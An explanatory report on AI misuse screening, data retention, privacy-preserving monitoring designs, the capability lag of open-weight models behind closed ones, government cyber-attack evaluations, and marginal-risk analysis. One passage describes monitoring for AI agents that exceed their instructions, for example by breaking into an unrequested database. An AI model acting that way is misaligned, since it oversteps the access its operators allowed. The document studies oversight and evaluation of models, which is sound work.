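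OpenAI's promise of zero data retention has conditions too. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude a model from it for specific customers, after telling them in writing. One of two arrangements then applies. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted records on its own servers and keeps staff from reading them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it can impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may store exchanges that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore closer than the headlines of August suggested. Anthropic stores data by default but exempts some customers, while OpenAI lets approved customers avoid storage unless certain risks arise.

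### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's design also stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Monitoring software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into a database that nobody asked them to open.

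When the software finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security staff collect the case and decide what to do. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its systems. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but the customer pays for the storage.

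Screening also takes up the customer's staff time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer is now responsible for the queue of alerts. Large banks may prefer this because they already employ people to watch for dishonest staff, and rules on privileged or confidential information often limit who else may see it.

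This works well when the customer and Anthropic want the same thing. A bank, for example, wants to know if a thief is using its credentials or an agent is out of control. It works much less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The Chinese studio that used Claude to populate its dating apps with invented people is unlikely to have acted on a Safety Case about its own fraud. Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, but doesn't specify what, if anything, Anthropic receives. OpenAI's design is stronger here because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can close the account. Anthropic reduces its risk by limiting the safeguards to eligible organisations, which may be enough as long as there are few of them.

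Neither announcement explains whether the software can compare one customer's records with another's. This matters for cases like that of the French-speaking activist who ran a campaign on API keys belonging to many owners. Each owner might notice something odd in its own records, but only someone who can compare the records would see a single campaign.

### What outsiders can't check

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written in early September, criticizes both companies for blurring the distinction between employees seeing a conversation and software reading it. A company's software may read a conversation in full even when employees can't see it. The software has to decrypt records before scanning them, wherever they are stored. With customer-controlled keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the records, so the customer has to take part. This protects the records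 from a curious employee or a thief who steals OpenAI's key, but the customer still has to trust what OpenAI says about how the software uses the text after reading it.

OpenAI has since published a technical paper on its system. Anthropic published one for the June rule, and the original version of its help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, pointed to that paper. By early September, Anthropic had given few details of the newer design. Neither company had by then published an independent audit or the exact criteria by which its software judges an activity unsafe. Some secrecy about the criteria is reasonable, because attackers would read them too, but an audit wouldn't need to reveal them.

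It is also unclear which records a court could obtain. In 2025 OpenAI could tell the judge that it had no data from customers with zero data retention. Some of those customers now hold up to 30 days of records that OpenAI's system placed with them. According to DeepLearning.AI, neither company has addressed whether a plaintiff suing OpenAI could demand those records. A customer can certainly face such a demand in its own lawsuit.

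Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data is entirely feasible but hard to verify. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information over time. In his view, zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

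### Summaries that leave out individuals

A host can also learn how people use its model without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), was an early system of this kind. A model read each conversation and noted features such as its topic. Software grouped conversations with similar features, and the model, which was instructed to leave out anything that could identify a person, wrote a short description of each group. Clio then discarded groups that came from too few people, and a further check looked for any remaining private details. Analysts saw only descriptions such as "help with job applications".

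Clio was mainly a research tool, but it also helped with screening. It revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, which nobody had noticed in single conversations because each request looked ordinary. Anonymous summaries can show where to look for misuse, but Anthropic had to identify the people in the network before it could ban their accounts.

In February 2025 Anthropic described a related method for models that operate a computer. It summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can spot something like a click farm (a business that fakes visits to websites or adverts) before reading any session in full. The method finds offenders better than Clio does but protects their privacy less.

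*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google researchers, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Roughly, removing any one conversation from the data must barely change the probability of any output. Under a common setting, one conversation can multiply that probability by at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance. If an alarm would go off by chance 0.1% of the time, one conversation asking for help with a nerve agent could raise that to at most about 0.27%. The guarantee therefore protects innocent users but also makes a lone offender nearly impossible to detect. It is weaker for someone with many conversations, but summaries of this kind are suited to studying trends and large networks, not to catching one dangerous person.

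### Inference in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware is meant to give users of a hosted model some of the privacy of a local one. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests proof of what software the server is running. The chip returns a signed fingerprint of the software, and the device compares it with one the host has published. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed program can open it. The model produces its answer within the encrypted memory, and the program can discard the text afterwards.

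Apple built Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, on similar principles. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, stores nothing and lets outside researchers inspect the software. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messenger Signal, launched a chatbot called Confer in December 2025 that runs open-weight models in sealed hardware. Its users get a larger model than they could run at home, and Confer can't read what they write.

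TEE.fail, published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from sealed hardware made by Intel and AMD. The risk is much smaller than with an open database, because the attacker has to get into the data centre. But the data centre's operator already has that access, and is one of the parties the user wants protection from.

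A host could still screen for misuse on sealed hardware by running a classifier inside it and letting only the verdict out. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He also argues that they can give guarantees that outsiders can check, whereas a policy has to be taken on trust. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

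Sealing the classifier creates serious problems for screening. If it wrongly flags a chemist, nobody at the host can read the exchange and correct the mistake unless the chemist shares it. Each update changes the classifier's fingerprint, so users' devices have to accept new software, and someone should check that the update doesn't let more information out of the seal. A sealed classifier will also miss any form of misuse that its designers didn't foresee. People discovered many of the cases in Anthropic's September report by following up leads and reading what they found.

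### Compared with local use

Running a model locally is simpler than any of these designs because nothing leaves the user's machine. The user doesn't have to trust a promise about staff or check a fingerprint, and a court order to the model's maker would not produce any of the user's conversations.

| Arrangement | Where exchanges are kept | What the host's staff can see | Misuse it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
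| 30-day retention | With the host or its cloud partner | Flagged exchanges | Operations slower than 30 days or split between companies |
| Plain zero data retention | Nowhere | Suspected child-abuse images only | Anything visible only across requests |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage, if flagged or sampled | Category and severity of alerts | Patterns among unrecorded exchanges |
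| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's storage | No prompts or replies | Misuse by the customer itself |
| Group summaries | With the host | Descriptions of groups | Lone offenders |
| Sealed hardware | Nowhere, or under encryption | Nothing, or a verdict | Anything the built-in classifier doesn't recognise |
| Local use | User's own machine | There is no host | All of it |

Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy. The conversations may remain on the user's disk, where a thief, a virus or the police can find them. If the model searches the web, the search engine receives the query. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own server can read everything its staff write to it, and some will. A user who runs the model on a rented machine has to trust a cloud company again, although not the one that made the model.

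The main drawback of full privacy is that most people have to use a weaker model, because few individuals can afford a server for the largest open-weight models. A hospital or a government may find the price reasonable.

### The case for privacy and the case for storage

The civil-liberties argument begins with what people tell chatbots. They ask about illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes they fear they have committed, often before telling anyone else. Marlinspike compares this to confessing to a data lake, a huge store of information that a company keeps for later use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during the dispute over the 2025 court order that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Users currently have no such legal privilege. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American campaign group, wants the police to need a warrant for chat logs, as they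 do for email, and wants companies to resist bulk demands for users' records.

DeepLearning.AI also objects to the companies' discretion. They decide what counts as unsafe and can change the definition, so a customer can't know in advance which prompts an employee might read. DeepLearning.AI prefers the rules of ordinary cloud storage, where the provider looks at a customer's data only if a court or similar legal process compels it to. The comparison seems a little generous to cloud companies, which also scan for some kinds of abuse, but predictable rules would help users whichever side one takes.

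On the safety side, Houze and Anthropic both argue that the most serious risks often appear only when a host sees many interactions together. There is good evidence for this, since the dating-app fraud and the Russian equipment buyer both looked ordinary when each exchange was viewed alone. Stored records can also clear innocent users who were flagged by mistake, and Forrester lists reducing such errors among Anthropic's stated purposes.

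This evidence supports keeping records for some weeks, but gives less support to having the host store them or its staff read them. Within three months of the June rule, Anthropic announced a design in which it does neither, after many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with retention. If that design performs as well as the company says, the host's storage was never strictly necessary for those customers. If it performs worse, their added privacy comes with some loss of safety. No published test compares the design with storage by the host.

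Individual users, who have the least bargaining power, have gained nothing from the dispute. Axios points out that OpenAI's zero data retention controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic still stores what its individual subscribers write. A bank employee who asks Claude about a merger at work can have the exchange stored under the bank's own encryption keys, but if the same employee asks about a breast lump from a personal account, Anthropic stores the question on its servers.

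## How far do open-weight models lag the best closed ones?

Screening can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals only while no open-weight model has it. Most estimates from 2026 put this period at between two and ten months. Users lose privacy when hosts watch for the worst uses of a new ability, and they get something substantial in return if the period is ten months but much less if it is two. The estimates differ partly because testers measure different abilities and partly because they count the months differently.

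### Points and months

Testers can measure the gap in points by comparing the scores of the best open-weight model and the best closed one on the same day. They can also measure it in months, called the capability lag, by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch fits a statistical model to the available results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. It sets the scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

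Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The best closed model when Kimi K2.6 came out was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, about six points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to nearly eight points. The lag in months stayed the same, because it depends on when a closed model first reached 151.6.

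Measuring the lag in months is more useful for evaluating screening, because a host needs to know how long it has before people can get the same ability elsewhere.

All these scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps with its ranges for Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) and GPT-5.4 Pro (155.1 to 165.4). At the top of its range, Kimi K2.6 would have matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was only six weeks older, but at the bottom it would have fallen short of GPT-5, which was more than eight months older.

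Comparing the ranges like this overstates the uncertainty, because an unusually easy set of benchmarks would raise both models' scores together. Epoch therefore creates many random variations of its data, dropping some benchmark results and counting others more than once. For each variation, it recalculates every score and compares the two models.

### Epoch's averages

Epoch measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged eight points.

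The four-month average depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the variations, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch requires the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average rises to six months. The eight-point gap suggests a similar lag of about seven months, since Epoch reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Six months therefore seems a fairer summary of early 2026 than four.

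In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about seven points. That average covered nearly three years, from January 2023. The newer one covers five months, so a single early or late release affects it much more. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

### Why private tests give a longer lag

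Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, including the developers whose models it tests. They can train a model on the questions by accident, or deliberately train it on thousands of similar exercises. Both are harder with a private benchmark, because its owner keeps the questions secret.

A 2026 comparison found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

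The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Epoch also suspects this and warns that its own averages may understate the lag as a result. But private tests may somewhat overstate it. Their owners often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured server makes a model look weaker than it is. Some closed-model companies may also have seen questions from these tests, since the questions have to pass through their servers.

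*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is helpful because one tester ran both kinds of benchmark. Z.ai is the name Zhipu AI uses abroad. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and ran the model on servers it rented. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
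|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

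In mathematics, every model scores close to full marks, so the test can't show a gap even if there is one. In programming, GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test but 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

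The exploit test is public and still shows a large gap, so secrecy can't fully explain the gap. It also depends on how difficult a task is and how many developers have trained for it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a listing of the group's research, includes a test of how well models understand photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained for that task, and open-weight models lagged by about seven months on it.

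CAISI combines its benchmarks into a scale on which a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher. On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag six months.

### The latest general figures

Several much stronger models have come out since. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for leading open-weight models up to 3 December, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag runs from when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

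| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out since. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

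The 64 days are therefore the lag at its shortest. An average over every day, like Epoch's, also includes the weeks or months before a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka also uses single scores without error ranges, so a small error in one score could match an open-weight model to a different closed model and change the lag.

People disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match an early closed leader in each. They took well over a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first era and 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the second. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with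 each era. This slightly overstates the change, since both recent figures are more than half of 8.5 months. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend.

They also caution that although Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw no acceleration. In February, he estimated a steady lag of about six months and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in the future. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. The direction of the trend seems to depend on which benchmarks and starting models people choose, but since 2024 the lag has mostly stayed within a few months of half a year.

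### The British cyberattack tests

General scores can be misleading about any one dangerous ability. The most detailed study of cyberattacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. It judged 18 suitable for someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at every level of difficulty. The result is least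 certain for the expert tasks, where the danger is greatest, because there were only eight of them. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best attackers even when it was new.

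AISI combined the two kinds of test and put the lag at four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell from a run whether a model stalled because it couldn't perform the next step of the attack or because it lost track of a long task. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, since the simulated one has no defenders or alarms.

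The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use, at the developers' advertised prices.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attack run | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One short task, GLM-5.2 compared with Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One short task, V4-Pro compared with Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one attack run with Opus. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 76% of the time. Repeated runs can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness, but they won't help if it fails at the same step every time.

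### Stronger open-weight models, and a moving target

The American and British test results agree fairly well. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, a lag of four months. In July the two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3 together, just before its weights became public. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

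Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten runs. The first model to do so was Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced less than four months earlier, in April 2026. But by the time Kimi K3 succeeded, the best closed models were completing the attack in six or seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3 had therefore caught up if the measure is whether a model can ever complete the attack, but not if it is how often the model does so.

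Its results were weaker on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. (GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report, which gives some idea of how much these scores vary between evaluations.) But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

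In October 2026, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its score matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with better security than the old one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June. That is a lag of about five months, compared with 64 days on the general index. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network.

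AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. The danger has still grown, because an attacker's chances depend on how good the open-weight model is rather than on how far it trails the best closed one. In June, GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through "The Last Ones". Five months later, people could download a model that was as good at carrying out attacks as one of the strongest models of early summer.

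For some requests, closed models may also lose their advantage before an open-weight model matches them, because a weaker model that complies can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. CAISI tests closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. In June 2026, a criminal couldn't use Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 would pass a request for an exploit to a weaker model if a classifier flagged the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks.

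### On a home computer

The open-weight models with the shortest lags need a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch thought the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

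That estimate is more than a year old. If it still holds, a home user in December 2026 can run a model comparable to the best closed models as of some point between December 2025 and June 2026. At the lower end, it would be roughly as capable as GPT-5.2, which is good enough for a great deal of ordinary fraud and propaganda but much worse at hacking than the current leading models.

Long attacks are especially hard to run at home. Suppose the model writes 5 million of the 100 million tokens in one of AISI's attack runs and reads the rest. The hobbyist who got Kimi K3 working at 3.11 tokens a second would need more than 18 days for the output alone. An attacker in a hurry has to rent a bigger machine or use a managed host, and either can leave traces. This gives defenders some extra time against people with little money, but none against a government or a well-funded gang.

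### Models still inside the companies

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model reaches the public, or at least a few outsiders. The companies have their models for some time before that. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Mythos in the middle of February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out.

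Adding those 114 days to the 148 between the releases of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a lag of 262 days, or nearly nine months. The February date is a guess, but the calculation shows how much the hidden period can add to the lag. During that period, a company may test safeguards and warn software makers. It can also use the unreleased model in its own research, which may help it stay ahead.

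Epoch acknowledges that its average leaves out unreleased models, since it can only score models with enough public results. The leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open-weight developers may also hold models back, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than a calculation from one side suggests. It is probably longer, because the closed companies are the ones known to withhold models for months.

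For screening, though, the public lag is the right measure. Nobody outside a company can misuse a model that only its staff can access, and hosts don't need to screen its use until they offer it to customers.

### Does distillation keep the lag short?

Distillation partly explains why the lag is not longer, even though the leading American companies have far more money and computing power than their open-weight rivals. A developer sends a closed model a large number of prompts, collects the replies and trains its own model to predict them token by token. The developer pays for the requests and a comparatively short round of training, but not for the research that produced the closed model's replies.

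Lambert thinks constant distillation probably explains much of the catching up, but expects it to matter less in future. Developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, software checks the results and training strengthens whatever worked. A copied answer gives the student model one good solution, but not the trial and error behind it or the thousands of practice tasks that the original developer built.

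Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to train Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. If he meant Fable 5, Moonshot had only about 18 days of public access to it before launching Kimi K3 on 16 July, because Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for most of June. That might be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but Moonshot can't have built all of Kimi K3 that way.

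The Decoder suggests that the accusation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on cyberattacks. If Moonshot had trained it mainly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, it would have learned little about attacks. Rerouting hacking questions away from Fable 5 would have had the same effect. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking than into the benchmarks customers look at. Whatever the cause, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks within a few months.

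Companies can make distillation harder by hiding part of a model's output, as well as by rerouting suspected attempts and closing accounts. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since o1-preview in 2024, partly to protect its competitive position, so anyone training a model on their outputs gets the answers without the full reasoning.

None of these measures is likely to stop a determined company, which can spread ordinary-looking programming questions over many accounts, resellers and stolen logins. The most reliable protection is to give a model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this also keeps it from nearly all honest customers.

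It is hard to say how many months all this adds to the lag. Measuring it would require comparing two versions of the same open-weight model, one trained on a closed model's answers and one not. Distillation also complicates laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them, because a good copy can need much less than the original.

### Time to prepare

The best argument for screening a closed model, even if open-weight models will eventually match it, is that delaying misuse is useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

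Anthropic put this into practice with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but gave only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had similar models. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 such a model because it too can build complete exploits on its own. It was available by 21 August, so the defenders had about four months. The post is from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, but 10,000 is a large number even if many of the flaws were minor.

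Another closed model can also end a head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. This is less serious than the release of an equally capable open-weight model, because OpenAI can screen requests and close accounts. But a careful company can't guarantee the lead by itself, because the lead lasts only as long as every other host with a comparable model also guards it well.

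The argument also depends on how defenders use the time, because finding flaws faster helps only if users also install patches faster. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and then millions of people have to install it. A hospital with old machines and two technicians may need longer than four months. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox patches into working exploits before users received the update.

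Preparation time is most useful where a defence can be ready within months. Software makers can often work that fast, but developing a vaccine or changing the rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA usually takes much longer. AISI's and CAISI's cyber results also don't show how long the lag is for biological weapons. CAISI did find that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. That is a measure of the model's willingness to answer, and it is little evidence of whether the answers would work.

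Defenders can't count on the average lag either. In July AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. By December AISI had found an open-weight model that matched Mythos 5. On general tests, the lag at release has ranged from 64 to 175 days within a single month, so a bank that plans its repairs around a six-month lag may have only two months to make them.

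Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to get the basics right and to use AI in their own defence, and AISI thinks the short lag makes that advice more urgent. When a new closed model comes out, defenders have a few months to prepare before open-weight models can do the same things. That time has run out for the abilities Kimi K3.1 Pro already has, because anyone with a large enough server can now run the model without a host monitoring its use.

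## What harm has come from open-weight models so far?

The clearest harm so far is fake sexual imagery of adults and children, which offenders can make on an ordinary computer. AI-assisted cyberattacks also rose sharply in autumn 2026. Cheap open models contributed, but it is not known how much. The best evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments with volunteers, not from attacks.

Misuse of a model doesn't by itself show that releasing it did harm. A fraudster who writes scam emails with an open-weight model might otherwise have used a closed one or written them by hand. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools.

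### Working out what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government work differently.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe what already protects people, such as spam filters or laws.
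4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm. If the comparison is with a closed model, check how well its safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with AI of their own.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, using the evidence available in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
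|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing harm | Attackers already had free automated tools | People had long used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
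| What open models add | No known case of successful malicious use | Models tuned to depict one person, which non-experts can use, and several real incidents |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

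"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology. It rated that risk as low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for making non-consensual sexual images. It also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies may still be right, but on their own they don't show that open-weight models increase the risk.

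The low rating for finding flaws is now out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their advantage and that better models would not change the balance much. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), disputed these assumptions in September 2026. Chismon argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

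Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework leaves out the benefits of a release, so it can't determine whether a company should release a model. They also acknowledge that it covers only threats someone has already thought of.

### Small increases and a rising baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each of 20 releases raised the risk of a serious attack by 5% over the previous level, each company could honestly report a small increase, but the final risk would be more than 2.6 times the original. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and add that a model's effect on risk after release is hard to estimate.

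The baseline rises because each release adds to what people can already do. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, attackers already had GLM-5.3. Moonshot could correctly argue that withholding its model would not have taken GLM-5.3 away from anyone, but the next company can say the same about Kimi K3.1 Pro. The argument works for each decision alone, but it would justify almost any series of releases in which each model was only slightly more dangerous than the last. Also comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, would show the total increase in danger.

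The total doesn't have to grow, though. The 2025 report also points out that better defences can keep marginal risk low while models improve. If software makers fix flaws in days instead of months, a stronger model may add less danger than a weaker one did two years earlier.

Few developers do these calculations properly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, says most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. It also says a comparison on the day of release can't show how much harm will follow, since people may later remove the model's safeguards through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also think it's unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

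### Sexual imagery

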